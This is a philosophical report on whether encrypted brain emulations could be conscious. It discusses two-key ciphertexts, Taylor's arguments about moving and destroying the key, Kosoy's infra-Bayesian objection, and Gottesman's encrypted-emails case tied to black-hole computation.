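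Bootstrapping is a reason to think the groups do belong to the machine. Ordinary chips keep restoring slightly wrong voltages to a clean high or low level, so it makes sense to sort the voltages into two kinds. Bootstrapping does the same for noisy ciphertexts, and it can even turn a damaged ciphertext into a clean encryption of one bit or the other. Ma and Kanai cite the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini for the view that a grouping of physical states into digits isn't arbitrary if the mechanism's own processing determines it. By this standard, an encrypted run with bootstrapping has a good claim to realize Ruth's emulation. The claim is weaker for a run too short to need bootstrapping.

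A further difficulty is that two machines can produce identical outputs when only one has a loop. In the companion paper's example, one machine stores the variable y in a single register and updates it at every step. The other is "unrolled", with a fresh component holding y at each step. Fixing the register's value affects every later step, but you would have to fix a series of components in the unrolled machine to get the same effect. The machines therefore have different internal structures, and a theory on which experience requires feedback might count only the one with the loop as having experiences.

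An encrypted Ruth needn't be unrolled, even though FHE evaluates circuits without loops. Wegloop and Vach point out that the output of one cycle can contain the current brain state, which then becomes part of the input to the next. The operator can therefore reuse the same circuit and memory for every moment of Ruth's hour.

### One ciphertext with two keys

All of this assumes that one key gives the correct reading. Wegloop and Vach construct a case in which two different keys both work. They simplify the whole-number scheme by leaving out the noise, so that a bit x becomes

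c = x + pq,

where the key p is a prime number and q is a non-zero whole number. The remainder after dividing c by p is the bit. With the keys 3 and 5, four ciphertexts cover every combination of two bits:

| Ciphertext | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

Their example ciphertext, (15, 6, 10, 16, 16, 15, 10, 6, 10), decrypts to 001110101 with key 3 and to 010110010 with key 5. They show that the method works for any two plaintexts, with any two different primes as keys.

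They then evaluate a circuit of ten gates on this ciphertext. AND multiplies its two inputs, NOT subtracts its input from 1, and OR calculates 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). For example, the first OR gate turns 15 and 6 into −69. The final result is −1,223,600,000. This decrypts to 1 with key 3, because it is one more than a multiple of 3, and to 0 with key 5, because it is a multiple of 5. The machine evaluated the circuit once, without using either key, and each answer is what the circuit would have produced from the corresponding plaintext.

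Wegloop and Vach turn this into an argument about experience. They imagine a person in a room who watches a video while a camera and microphone record their reactions, and a program that produces the same recordings from the same videos. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a program always produces the same output as a person, running it produces the same experience that the person would have. Wegloop and Vach call this assumption Ψ.
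2. A video of someone asking your name and a video of a cat playing with yarn cause different experiences.
3. There is a ciphertext that decrypts to the name video with one key and to the cat video with the other.
4. If you encrypt the name video with the first key, evaluate the program and decrypt the result with the same key, you get the reactions of someone who saw the name video. By Ψ, this produces the name experience.
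5. If you encrypt the cat video with the second key and do the same, Ψ implies that you produce the cat experience.
6. The evaluation is identical in both cases. If experience depends only on the program being evaluated and its input, and not on how somebody encrypted that input (assumption Σ), the two procedures must produce the same experience.

This contradicts the second step, so Wegloop and Vach reject Ψ. They also consider rejecting Σ, which would mean that the ciphertext's history affects the experience. But a random number generator could have produced the same ciphertext, and they argue that it would then be unclear which of the identical ciphertexts leads to the experience we want to simulate. They conclude that consciousness cannot be simulated either way.

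They allow that a simulation may have experiences of some kind, and conclude only that these would not generally resemble a person's experiences in the simulated situation. They also think it may be possible to replicate an experience by replicating the physical processes behind it.

The option of rejecting Σ deserves more attention than they give it. If the history of a ciphertext matters, then actually encrypting the name video might reliably produce the name experience, even though an identical ciphertext from a random number generator would not. This view is odd, but it still allows simulation, provided the simulator prepares the input in the right way.

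### One run or two?

Computational functionalists do not have to accept Ψ, because it is about behaviour. They can deny that a gigantic table of stored responses has a person's experiences, even if it always gives the right output. Wegloop and Vach accept that there may be reasons other than similar behaviour for linking a program to an experience. Their example still poses a problem for computational functionalism, because we can replace "the same output" in Ψ with "the same computation". If the evaluation implements both the name computation and the cat computation, which experience does it produce?

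An encrypted run could carry out the same computation and several at once. The following analysis of the example is original to this report. A whole number's remainder after dividing by 15 carries the same information as its two remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5, because the Chinese remainder theorem implies that you can work out either from the other. Adding or multiplying two numbers adds or multiplies their remainders for 3 and their remainders for 5 separately.

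The circuit's final result leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 15, and 10 encodes the pair (1, 0), as in the table of ciphertexts. The machine has calculated both answers, and each key recovers one of them.

We can test this by changing an input. Replacing the second ciphertext, 6, with 16 changes a bit of the key-3 plaintext from 0 to 1 and leaves the key-5 plaintext unchanged. The circuit now gives −3,670,800,000, which decrypts to 0 with both keys, so only the key-3 answer has changed. Other replacements change only the key-5 answer. The two computations share memory and multiplications, but neither affects the other.

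A stereo record similarly carries left and right channels in one groove. The needle makes only one movement at a time, but we still say the record has two channels, not one channel with two interpretations, and the groove has enough physical detail for both. In the same way, each number in Wegloop and Vach's machine has to encode one of four combinations, while a number that carried one bit would only have to encode one of two values. This view fits their remark that one series of encrypted evaluations could simulate two video calls at once, with no more evaluations than a plaintext program would need for one call.

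If the machine carries out two computations, a computational functionalist can say that it produces two experiences. The apparent contradiction comes from assuming that one evaluation produces exactly one experience, which would then have to be both the name experience and the cat experience. Shagrir argues on other grounds that a single system could implement several complex programs at once under the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's. He adds that if implementing the right program is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. He counts this against the view that computation is enough, and anyone who finds two minds in one set of registers incredible will agree with him, but it is not a contradiction. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) lists a related "slicing" problem for computational functionalism,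 in which one computation divides into several and so seems to yield several experiences.

Other theories may rule out counting both. Integrated information theory, for example, allows a system only one experience, at the scale where its causal structure is most integrated. Its defenders would look at the hardware, not the number of keys, to determine how many experiences there are.

Ordinary encryption doesn't produce a second mind in this way. Wegloop and Vach need both plaintexts to build the ambiguous ciphertext, and they have to choose each q so that both plaintexts encrypt to the same number. Suppose somebody encrypts nine bits with key 3 and chooses each q at random. Decrypting a ciphertext with key 5 can leave any remainder from 0 to 4, and only 0 and 1 are bits. The chance that all nine ciphertexts give a bit is about one in 3,800, and even then the bits would be random. For a file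 large enough to describe a brain, the chance of finding a second person by accident is negligible.

The simplified scheme is also insecure, as Wegloop and Vach acknowledge. Without noise, every encryption of 0 is a multiple of the key. Anyone who knows that 15 and 6 both encrypt 0 under the same key can work out that the key is 3, the only prime that divides both. This doesn't refute the argument, which depends on a ciphertext having two readings, not on its being secret. But it limits what we can infer about Ruth from the example, because the keys published for a secure run of her hour would normally fit only one secret key.

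### Would every interpretation produce an experience?

Wegloop and Vach anticipate the reply that the machine produces both experiences. They formulate it as another assumption, Φ, that a computation creates every experience we can interpret it as simulating. They agree that Φ removes the contradiction, but think it implies that there are experiences nearly everywhere.

They illustrate this with a shaken box of sand. Each grain's position supplies some measurable bits. You search through all the ways of selecting and ordering these bits for one that initially spells out the input to a brain emulation and later spells out its output. There are so many ways that one will almost certainly work. For an input of 100 bits and a supply of 200, their formula gives a better than even chance of success within about 10⁻²⁹ of the average time between random bit flips. With a supply of only 100 bits,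 it would take about 10³⁰ flips. They conclude that, under Φ, many common physical processes would create a vast number of experiences, so nobody could simulate a specific one.

But the box of sand has the same problem as Putnam's rock. The selected grains fit one input and one output. With a different input, the same grains would almost certainly not have given the right output, and no grains correspond to the steps in between. A functionalist can use Chalmers's conditions to accept the two keys and reject the sand, because keys 3 and 5 give the right answers for all 262,144 pairs of nine-bit plaintexts, and the right values at every gate along the way.

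## Does it matter where the key is, or whether it still exists?

The operator can run Ruth's hour without the secret key. The key's owner could keep it in a drawer, send it to another galaxy or destroy it, and every step of the run would be the same. But if Ruth's experience depends on whether other people can read her state, it might depend on where the key is or whether the key still exists.

Jason Resch raised several versions of this question in January 2017, in his message to the Everything List, an email discussion group. He asked whether somebody has to decrypt the final state for any consciousness to occur. Would decrypting the state after every step produce consciousness along the way, and would skipping some of those steps change what the person experiences? What if somebody deletes the key before the computation starts? He also asked whether readers would let a doctor upload them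 in this form, which might give them perfect privacy or accidentally turn them into zombies.

One member replied that encryption should make no difference, because he can't decrypt his own brain either. He isn't aware of his neural processes, and even if he were, he couldn't match them to his thoughts. This is a good answer to Resch's worry that an encrypted person would need the key to reach his own thoughts. When Ruth remembers her brother's letter, the machine applies the program's memory steps to ciphertexts, and the resulting ciphertexts affect what she does next without needing to be decrypted.

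Another member thought that deleting the key would change nothing for the encrypted person, who would nonetheless probably never appear again to the people who had lost it. The member would still turn the doctor down, because he feared failing to arrive where he meant to go, rather than dying. He would also refuse an ordinary teleporter if he learned that its operators had lost the key to the box that reassembles him.

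Resch's questions about decrypting during the run raise a problem for the view that decryption creates the experience. Suppose the owner decrypts a copy of Ruth's state once every simulated minute, leaving the original untouched. If each decryption creates an experience, Ruth has about sixty moments of toothache with nothing in between, even though her run is identical to one that nobody looked at. If only the final decryption does, a short calculation after four o'clock must create the whole hour of pain.

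### Taylor's three premises

Taylor turned these intuitions into a step-by-step argument in October 2025. She assumes that a digital computer running a brain emulation can be conscious, and that secure FHE is possible. She then adds three premises:

1. A conscious emulation is still conscious if somebody encrypts it and keeps the key nearby.
2. Moving the key one centimetre further away makes no difference, so many such moves, up to a distance of one light-year, make no difference either.
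3. Destroying the key when it is far away makes no difference.

It follows that an encrypted emulation can be conscious even if no key exists anywhere. Taylor considers this probable rather than certain.

### Is encryption just another virtual machine?

A virtual machine is a program that imitates a computer so that other software can run on it. It can let a laptop run a game written for an old console, even though the laptop's chip can't run the console's instructions directly. Taylor thinks that anyone who accepts that computers could be conscious has to accept some layers of this kind, and that encryption with the key at hand is one more layer.

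Taylor supports this view with the thought that you "can't get something from nothing". The corporation that encrypts its emulated workers can later decrypt everything they produced, which might include papers about consciousness and a full history of their brain states. Nobody has operated on the emulations to remove whatever part is responsible for experience. She therefore doubts that the workers could have produced all this without being conscious.

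The machine does an enormous amount of computing, so "nothing" is misleading here. The corporation would get a conscious person's behaviour without the consciousness. Anyone who accepts that an unencrypted emulation is conscious has to explain why the same results are a sign of experience in that case but not when the emulation is encrypted.

Taylor calls the refusal to accept encrypted consciousness "picky quasi-functionalism". Someone who takes this position accepts that minds can run on silicon but not on ciphertexts, so they must name a difference between an encrypted run and an unencrypted one that matters for experience. One candidate is Ma and Kanai's requirement that a computation belong to the system itself, which may exclude some encrypted runs, such as those too short to need bootstrapping. So the refusal need not be arbitrary, but its grounds would apply equally wherever the owner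 kept the key.

Taylor also argues that if we knew encrypted emulations were not conscious, we would know that we are not living in an encrypted simulation, and that this seems a lot to learn from philosophy. This is weaker support, because any theory of consciousness implies that we are not one of the things it classes as unconscious. For example, if we know that stones feel nothing, we can conclude that we are not stones.

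An exchange in the comments on Aaronson's 2022 post suggests a better argument. A commenter called Zeb could imagine moving into a simulation one neuron at a time, but not into an encrypted one, because an encrypted neuron could not communicate with the rest of the brain. Aaronson suggested keeping the key while replacing the neurons and throwing it away at the end. The key could then be used to translate signals between encrypted and unencrypted neurons until every neuron was encrypted. Ruth would behave normally throughout, so anyone who thinks that encryption removes her toothache has to say whether the pain fades or suddenly stops. Gradual replacement already poses this problem for people who deny that a simulated brain is conscious. The exchange also shows that the key is needed only during the replacement, because once every neuron is encrypted there are no signals left to translate.

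### Can the key move away a centimetre at a time?

A light-year is about 950 quadrillion centimetres. An argument with that many steps should make us suspicious, because it resembles the sorites paradox. Taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, so it seems you could take away every grain and still have a heap.

Distance from a fire works similarly. Moving your chair back by a centimetre makes no noticeable difference, but a kilometre away you get no warmth. Suppose each centimetre between Ruth and the key removed a quintillionth of her original pain. Moving the key one centimetre would not matter to her, but at a distance of one light-year about 95% of the pain would be gone.

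The small steps are therefore not enough to make the argument. The key differs from the fire because heat travels from the fire to the chair, while nothing needs to travel from the key to the machine during the run. This reason applies equally at every distance. If it is a good one, the argument doesn't need the small steps, and the owner could move the key the whole light-year at once.

Taylor describes two ways to reject this premise. Ruth's experience could end when the key passes a threshold distance and return when the key is moved back by a centimetre. Or her experience could fade gradually with distance, although she would complain about her tooth just as much. Neither option is contradictory, but both require a law that connects a person's pain to the position of an object that has no effect on what she does. Taylor adds that the owner could finish the run while the key is far away,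 then bring the key back and decrypt the result. The opponent would again have to accept a complete memory of pain that nobody felt.

An opponent could give up the distance limit and require instead that somebody be able to retrieve the key. Taylor stops at a light-year partly because retrieval is still possible in principle at that distance. The expansion of the universe provides a boundary that isn't arbitrary, because it carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, and a key could go with them. But distance would then no longer be what matters. A key in the next room may also be impossible to retrieve if it is in a safe that nobody can open, so whether Ruth is in pain would depend on how secure the safe is.

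### Can destroying a distant key end an experience?

Taylor's argument about destroying the key relies on locality, the principle that what happens here can't depend directly on what happens far away. Suppose somebody destroys the key a light-year from Ruth, and this immediately changes her behaviour. The digits in the machine would have to change too, and the operator could detect this by comparing them with the digits from an earlier run of the same circuit on the same ciphertexts. Information about the key's destruction would then have travelled faster than light.

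So if destroying the key has an immediate effect, it must affect only Ruth's experience. She would go on writing to her brother about a toothache she had stopped feeling. Taylor compares this to the problem with philosophical zombies, whose talk about their feelings also doesn't depend on whether they have any.

Special relativity adds a difficulty that Taylor doesn't mention. Observers who move relative to one another can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If the key is destroyed one light-year away, there is a two-year period here during which some observers would say that it has already been destroyed and others that it hasn't. Ruth's hour could fall entirely within this period. There would then be no fact about whether the key still existed while she was running, and so no fact about whether she was in pain. An opponent could reply that the effect travels at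 the speed of light and reaches Ruth a year later. But something would still have to reach the machine and end the pain without changing any digit.

Rejecting Taylor's premise means accepting what she calls global but not local supervenience. Two whole universes that match physically would also match mentally, but two machines that match physically might not, because their surroundings could differ. Some properties work like this. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, however far away he is, and no signal has to reach her first. The ban on faster-than-light signals therefore doesn't prove that pain is independent of distant keys. It only shows that any dependence would have to work without a signal, as it does for the widow.

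Most people think pain goes on in the person who has it, unlike widowhood, which depends on someone else's death. The comparison with widowhood is more attractive to someone who thinks a machine computes only in relation to people who can interpret it. That person has a reason to care about the key, but they should also worry about emulations on unencrypted machines that everyone has forgotten how to read.

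Taylor then imagines that somebody destroys the key and somebody else later finds it, by guessing or by trying every possibility. If the key's existence matters, consciousness would presumably switch off and on again, with no effect on behaviour. An opponent might say that the search produces the experience, since searching is real computational work. Taylor finds this highly dubious, because trying keys is nothing like simulating a brain. The amount of work also depends on luck. Two searchers could recover the same hour of toothache, one at the first attempt and the other only after trillions of years.

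Even after every copy of the secret key is destroyed, the published keys normally still determine it, because only one secret key fits them. Another commenter under Aaronson's post, Peter, asked whether the mere existence of a short key obliges him to give an encrypted mind moral standing, even after a ritual that provably destroyed the key. Anyone who uses the simplicity of decryption to distinguish Ruth from a rock should probably answer yes, because destroying a key doesn't make it longer or more complicated.

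In an online discussion of Aaronson's 2014 talk, one commenter concluded that the key lets people prove that an encrypted emulation is conscious, but is not itself the emulation's consciousness. The commenter imagined a company whose staff must always carry the keys to their emulations. If an employee dropped his key down a drain while his emulation was working on a problem, he would lose his only way of checking on her. "Prove" is too strong, since decrypting the emulation shows what it is computing, not whether it feels anything. But the commenter is right to distinguish the means of checking for consciousness from consciousness itself, and this distinction explains why losing the key seems so important to outside observers.

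It also exposes a weakness in how Taylor's argument persuades. A reader may at first accept that the encrypted emulation has experiences because the key is nearby and somebody could check. The argument gives that reader no reason to keep this view once checking becomes impossible. A reader who accepts it because the key plays no part in the run doesn't need the steps that move the key from centimetres to a light-year away.

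### Kosoy's argument that Alice feels nothing

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, reached the opposite conclusion in a comment on Aaronson's 2022 post. Discussing Gottesman's case of Alice and the encrypted emails, she wrote that it should be possible to show rigorously that Alice has no experiences inside the encryption if Alice doesn't know the decryption key.

Her argument uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, according to AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes an agent that treats itself as an ordinary part of the universe, whereas most theories of rational agents start with a sharp division between the agent and everything else. The agent has to work out where it is by asking which inputs the universe is running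 its program on, so Kosoy and Appel need to define what it means for the universe to run a program.

Their agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as physics. Each of its hypotheses is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. A mathematical procedure called the bridge transform then works out which facts about programs the physical world settles. Roughly, you hold the physical history fixed and ask which outputs are still possible. If only one output fits, the universe has run the program. If several fit, it hasn't. The theory also allows for programs that have run only partially. ("Infra-Bayesian" refers to the agent's use of a whole set of probability distributions, where an ordinary Bayesian would use one.)

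A later restatement, *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism*, uses 7 × 9 as an example. If the history of the universe is consistent only with the answer 63, the calculation has taken place somewhere. The history could be equally consistent with 16 or 42 only if nobody had ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

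Kosoy's argument about Alice has five steps:

1. Alice experiences an input if and only if the universe is running her program on that input.
2. The universe is running a program if and only if its physical history would have been different had the program's output been different.
3. Whether the history would have been different depends on Alice's own model of the universe, which combines what she knows about physics and about mathematics.
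4. Under encryption, Alice can't predict how different outputs of her program would affect the state of the machine. In her model, that state is more or less random.
5. Alice should therefore not expect to experience anything while she is encrypted.

Kosoy adds that there may be an exception if Alice knows the key, or if she has enough computing power in her own mind to find it.

Suppose a program outputs one bit, and a lamp is on exactly when this bit differs from a secret bit, which serves as the key. If Alice knows that the secret bit is 0, she can infer from a lit lamp that the output was 1. If she doesn't know the secret bit, the output could have been 1 with a secret bit of 0, or 0 with a secret bit of 1, so in her model the universe has not run the program.

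Unlike the lamp's, the contents of Ruth's encrypted machine fit only one course of events in her simulated hour, because the published keys normally determine the secret key. Other possibilities remain open in Alice's model only because Alice can't do the mathematics that would rule them out. In the model of someone with unlimited computing power, the same machine would be running Ruth's program. Kosoy's conclusion therefore depends on the third step, where she uses Alice's limited knowledge to decide what the universe is running.

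Kosoy called her argument an informal sketch. None of the other comments under the post answers it, and no proof or retraction seems to have appeared since. A proof would have to deal with a limitation of the original theory. According to *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism*, every hypothesis that the original bridge transform produces leaves open the possibility that all computations are running. So the original theory could fail to guarantee that Alice has experiences, but it could not rule them out. That paper proposes a bridge transform without this limitation, and a proof would presumably need something like it.

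According to the restatement, the underlying philosophy is that existence depends on whether a computation is instantiated "anywhere in the universe in any way". Taken literally, this seems to include computations on ciphertexts.

### Should Ruth's pain depend on what she knows?

Kosoy's third step causes no problems in ordinary cases. Ruth doesn't need to understand neurons to know that her decisions affect what she writes, so in her own model the world depends on the output of her program. The same is true of anyone who has noticed that their arm moves when they decide to move it. Babies are a harder case because they know so little about physics or mathematics. A defender would have to count some very basic expectations as a model of the universe.

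Two encrypted copies of Ruth could differ only in that one memorised the secret key before the run. Their toothaches are otherwise the same, and they complain in the same words. If Kosoy's exception holds, the copy who knows the key may be in pain while the other feels nothing, but it is hard to see why memorising the key should make that difference.

Ruth could also be wrong about her situation. Suppose the operator encrypts her without telling her, and she believes she is running on an ordinary computer. In her model, her decisions affect the machine in ways she could predict, so by the third step her program is running and she has experiences. If she then learned the truth, her experiences would stop. Kosoy could reply that the relevant model is the one held by a well-informed Alice deciding whether to enter the encryption. But then the argument shows only what Alice should expect beforehand,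 and her expectation could be reasonable but false.

Later decryption causes another problem. The physical history in Kosoy's second step is the history of the whole universe, including what happens after the run. Suppose the owner decrypts Ruth's draft at four o'clock and posts it to her brother. If she had written something else, that history would have been different, and Ruth can know this in advance. By this test her program does seem to be running. Kosoy's denial would then apply most clearly to runs that nobody ever decrypts, and Taylor's corporation could not use it to excuse the way it treats its workers. But whether Ruth is in pain at half past three would depend on what the owner does after four, which is at least as odd as its depending on a key a light-year away.

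In a second comment, Kosoy suspected that people who have fallen into a black hole also have no experiences, because nobody could feasibly work out what is happening inside from what is observable at a distance. She said a precise analysis would need mathematics she wasn't ready to provide.

Her position is more plausible as advice about decisions, which is what Kosoy and Appel designed the theory for. If nobody will ever decrypt the run, nothing Alice does inside it will affect the outside world in a way she can predict, so she has little reason to plan for it. But she may still care about what happens to her there. Suppose somebody offers her family a large sum if she agrees to spend an hour under encryption with a severe toothache, after which the operator will delete the file. On Kosoy's view she should accept, because she has no pain to expect. On Taylor's view she will probably suffer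 for the full hour, and destroying the key first would not spare her.

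## What follows if an encrypted mind knows things nobody outside can work out?

If Ruth has her toothache during an encrypted run, she knows that her tooth hurts. But if the owner destroyed every copy of the secret key beforehand, an observer could know the machine's exact physical state and still have no feasible way to find out about the ache. Taylor thinks a mind in this position is probably conscious, and argues that the gap between what Ruth knows and what the observer can work out is a problem for physicalism, the view that everything real is physical.

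"Feasible" here means possible in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with only a small chance of error. Taylor assumes that no physical device can break the encryption in polynomial time, which is reasonable if quantum computers are the most powerful computers physics allows.

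### From physical states to mental states

Taylor distinguishes the physical state of the universe, its mental state (chiefly which minds believe what) and the state of reality as a whole. Reality could include more than physics. If our universe were a simulation, for example, reality would also include the computer running it, which nobody inside could examine. Three functions connect these states. For each state of reality r, f(r) is the physical state and g(r) is the mental state. The third function, h, takes a physical state and gives the mental state that goes with it. Taylor assumes that mental facts supervene on physical facts, so h exists and

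g(r) = h(f(r)).

Encrypting Ruth makes h harder to calculate, though h still exists. In the tenth step of her argument, Taylor concludes that nobody can calculate h in polynomial time if it covers encrypted minds. Otherwise anyone could use it to read Ruth's thoughts from the ciphertexts, which would break the encryption. Yet Ruth knows what she is thinking. She might also know the secret key, or the solution to a puzzle that nobody outside can solve. Taylor says that in this sense mind exceeds physics "epistemically".

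A complete history of the universe would include the key, because the owner generated it at some point. But Taylor argues that Ruth's present experience can't depend directly on the distant past, only on what is left of it. A commenter pointed out, however, that quantum physics is reversible, unless measurements really destroy information. Somebody who knew the exact present state of the whole universe, including the heat from the burnt key, could then calculate backwards to when the owner generated it. If quantum computers can simulate physics efficiently, the work would grow only moderately with the size and age of the universe.

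Taylor answers that the heat could spread far away or fall into a black hole, and that such distant remains shouldn't affect Ruth's mind anyway. This supports the narrower claim that nobody can efficiently read Ruth's mind from her machine and its surroundings. Someone with complete physical knowledge of the universe might still be able to find her toothache.

### Three ways to account for what Ruth knows

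The eleventh step concerns whether the mental facts are any easier to calculate from the whole of reality than from physics alone. Taylor describes three possible answers.

On path A, "mind exceeds reality". Even somebody who knew everything about reality and could use all its computing power would have no efficient way to work out that Ruth's tooth hurts. Taylor finds this unsatisfactory because producing Ruth's experience seems to take an extra computation, perhaps a search through possible decryptions, and there is nowhere in reality for that computation to happen.

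On path B, reality computes more than physics does. Taylor's analogy is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The grid can support any ordinary computation, so creatures in it could encrypt their messages with RSA. They would have no known way to break the code efficiently, but we could break it with a large quantum computer, because our physics allows better computers than theirs. Our universe might likewise run on something that can decrypt Ruth's thoughts easily.

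On path C, reality contains more information than physics does. It might contain not only facts about particles but also higher-level facts, such as that this machine is simulating a woman with a toothache. Nobody would then have to work these out from the particles. Taylor compares this loosely to HashLife, a program that runs the Game of Life faster by storing large patterns as well as single cells.

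She finds A the least intuitive and thinks it would be dogmatic to be confident in either B or C. She thinks B has the fewest conceptual problems, but it raises the question of why we find ourselves in a universe limited to quantum computing if reality can support something stronger. She tentatively holds that either B or C is true. Since both add something to reality beyond physics, she concludes that strict physicalism is false.

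### The rainbow objection

J Bostock, a commenter on Taylor's post, found path A the most intuitive of the three and saw no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should let anyone efficiently compute what is in it. Another commenter made a similar objection using a rainbow. The state of the air and light determines how the rainbow looks to someone in a field, who sees it at a glance. Someone who had only a list of every particle and light wave might find that appearance impossibly hard to reconstruct, but we don't conclude that the rainbow goes beyond physics. On this view, how hard something is to reconstruct depends on the observer's abilities and has no bearing on whether physics determines it.

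Taylor doubts that the rainbow is hard in the relevant sense. Reconstructing it would be laborious, but there is no known reason it should take more than polynomial time. Turbulence is hard to predict, but you can likewise read its present pattern from the present positions of the particles. She is probably right about the rainbow, but the objection doesn't depend on that example. The published keys for Ruth's run normally determine the secret key, and the fact that nobody can feasibly calculate it from them doesn't make it non-physical.

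Taylor replies that examples of this kind leave out somebody with access to the hidden fact. She mentions Chaitin's omega, a precisely defined number whose digits no program can keep calculating correctly. If a table contains n atoms, the table determines the nth digit of omega, although no general method could calculate that digit. This is unsurprising, because nobody observes the digit. Ruth does observe her toothache, so Taylor thinks that it must be real in a stronger sense and that something must have produced it.

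She supports this with a speed prior, a way of assigning probabilities that favours explanations requiring less computation. If you find a newly mined bitcoin, you assume that a computer somewhere did the calculations. If Ruth's experience takes a hard computation to produce, we should likewise ask where that computation happened. A commenter asked whether the same prior predicts that nobody will build large quantum computers, since simulating them could take most of the computation needed to simulate us. Taylor said no, but admitted the matter was complicated.

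The bitcoin comparison fails because nobody has to do the hard computation in Ruth's case. A bitcoin is evidence of a long search because anyone can check the result. Finding Ruth's key would also take a long search, but her run doesn't include one. The machine only evaluates her program on ciphertexts, which is slow but feasible. If Ruth knows the secret key or the answer to a hard puzzle, either somebody put it into her file or she worked it out during the run. Taylor notes that the file could in principle have come from a random number generator, with no key ever existing, but the chance that this would produce a working mind is negligible.

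If an encrypted mind reliably knew things that nobody had told it and that it had no time to work out, we would have reason to suspect a hidden source of computing power. Ruth's knowledge of her own toothache is not evidence of such a source.

### What this means for physicalism

A physicalist who believes the physical facts determine all the others can accept that h is hard to calculate. The argument even assumes that h exists. *The Duality of the Universe* (2008) notes that supervenience doesn't require the higher-level description to be definable in lower-level terms. It certainly doesn't require a quick way to calculate one from the other.

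If nothing exists beyond physics, then g is exactly as hard to calculate as h, and the physicalist is on path A. That position claims only that no efficient method works out the mental facts in every case. Its name, "mind exceeds reality", is misleading because it suggests that Ruth's toothache is something extra. Polynomial time is also a property of general methods, which have to work for inputs of any size. For Ruth's run alone, a short program with her key built in would decrypt everything quickly, and such a program is mathematically possible even if nobody can find it.

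The argument does count against a stronger view, that anyone with a complete microphysical description of a system could in practice work out everything else about it. Brains are partly readable, which may make this view seem natural for minds. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that inefficiencies, such as the slowness of computing on encrypted data, may push brains and neural networks towards simpler codes. If so, brains are partly readable because simpler codes are more efficient, and we can learn little from their readability about what it takes to be physical.

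Taylor may no longer find encrypted minds so puzzling. A commenter under *Celene's thoughts on consciousness*, evidently Taylor, mentions having written about encrypted consciousness and doesn't consider it paradoxical. The commenter sees a more central problem in the lack of an intelligible connection between physical and mental facts, which arises for any brain, encrypted or not.

### Alice and the secret emails

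One of Taylor's readers suggested a way to observe Ruth without her secret key. An observer could encrypt a copy of themselves with Ruth's public key, and the machine could then feed her encrypted thoughts into the encrypted observer. Gottesman's case of Alice and the encrypted emails, which Aaronson had reported three years earlier, uses a similar method.

Alice has the public key but not the secret key, so decrypting the emails would take her exponential time, which grows so fast that a long key puts the answer out of reach. Instead she does the following:

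1. She uploads her brain to a computer, which destroys the original.
2. She encrypts the emulation with the same public key as the emails.
3. The computer runs the encrypted emulation with the encrypted emails as its input.

If encrypted emulations have experiences, Alice now has the experience of reading the emails in plain text. Each step takes only polynomial time.

Alice can't tell anyone outside what she has read. Her reply would be encrypted too, and if she could send even a faint signal that depended on the emails, somebody could use it to break the encryption. The operator could restart her from an unencrypted backup, but that Alice would never have seen the emails.

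### Why Gottesman needed Alice

The case responded to an argument about black holes. According to the quantum extended Church–Turing thesis, a quantum computer can efficiently simulate anything that happens in nature. Susskind (2020), in *Horizons Protect Church-Turing*, considers somebody who has the quantum state of a black hole and wants to use it to work out what is behind the horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. This can take exponential time. But an observer who jumps in can quickly see, for example, whether there is a shock wave inside. Susskind concludes that the thesis is false as usually stated, and suggests limiting it to systems that can still communicate with the outside.

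Aaronson heard him present a later version in 2022, which could take place entirely inside a quantum computer, without a real black hole. Alice receives a quantum state that encodes an imaginary universe containing a black hole, using a mathematical description without gravity. Translating this description into ordinary terms of space and gravity seems to be easy for everything outside the black hole but exponentially hard for the inside. Alice therefore uploads herself to the computer, has it add her to the imaginary universe, and jumps into the black hole. The simulated Alice sees the answer but would need exponential time to get it out.

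Aaronson uses Gottesman's emails to argue by reductio ad absurdum that the simulated black hole doesn't refute the thesis. If it did, the emails would too, because Alice can enter the encryption as easily as she can enter the simulated black hole, and getting the answer out is equally hard in both cases. But few people would say that the emails show a new computing power in nature. From the outside, a computer has done some ordinary arithmetic. Whether anybody has read the emails depends on whether that computer counts as Alice, which is a question for the philosophy of mind.

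A commenter asked why Alice had to be conscious, since a simulated Mars rover could also record what was inside the black hole. Aaronson replied that with a rover, nobody would be tempted to see a violation, because only what people outside could measure would matter. So even the appearance of a violation requires somebody inside to have the experience, which Kosoy denies.

The reductio is less effective against a real black hole. Another commenter, Itai Bar-Natan, imagined building a black hole that matched the quantum state and sending a living person into it. To dismiss what that person learns, you would have to say that people inside physical black holes don't count. Aaronson expects that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate their experiences, but he calls this an open problem.

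### Is a black hole really like an encrypted file?

Aaronson also suggested that the translation between the two languages might itself be a form of FHE. *Black-Hole Radiation Decoding is Quantum Cryptography* (2022) mentions the idea as a speculation. Akers, Bouland and colleagues developed it further in *Holographic pseudoentanglement and the complexity of the AdS/CFT dictionary* (2024). In that title, AdS/CFT is the theory that relates the two languages, and the dictionary is the translation between them.

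They distinguish acting on the hidden universe from learning what it looks like. Under a quantum version of FHE, anyone can efficiently apply an operation to an encrypted state without being able to learn what the state is. Akers and colleagues build a toy model of the dictionary with the same property.

The comparison is imperfect because physicists usually assume that the dictionary is fully known, so it has no secret key. Akers and colleagues address this by putting a key inside the hidden universe, where it is very hard to read. Known quantum schemes also protect only a single copy of a state. With two copies, you can apply an operation to one and compare it with the other, which reveals something about the original. Akers and colleagues leave the question open.

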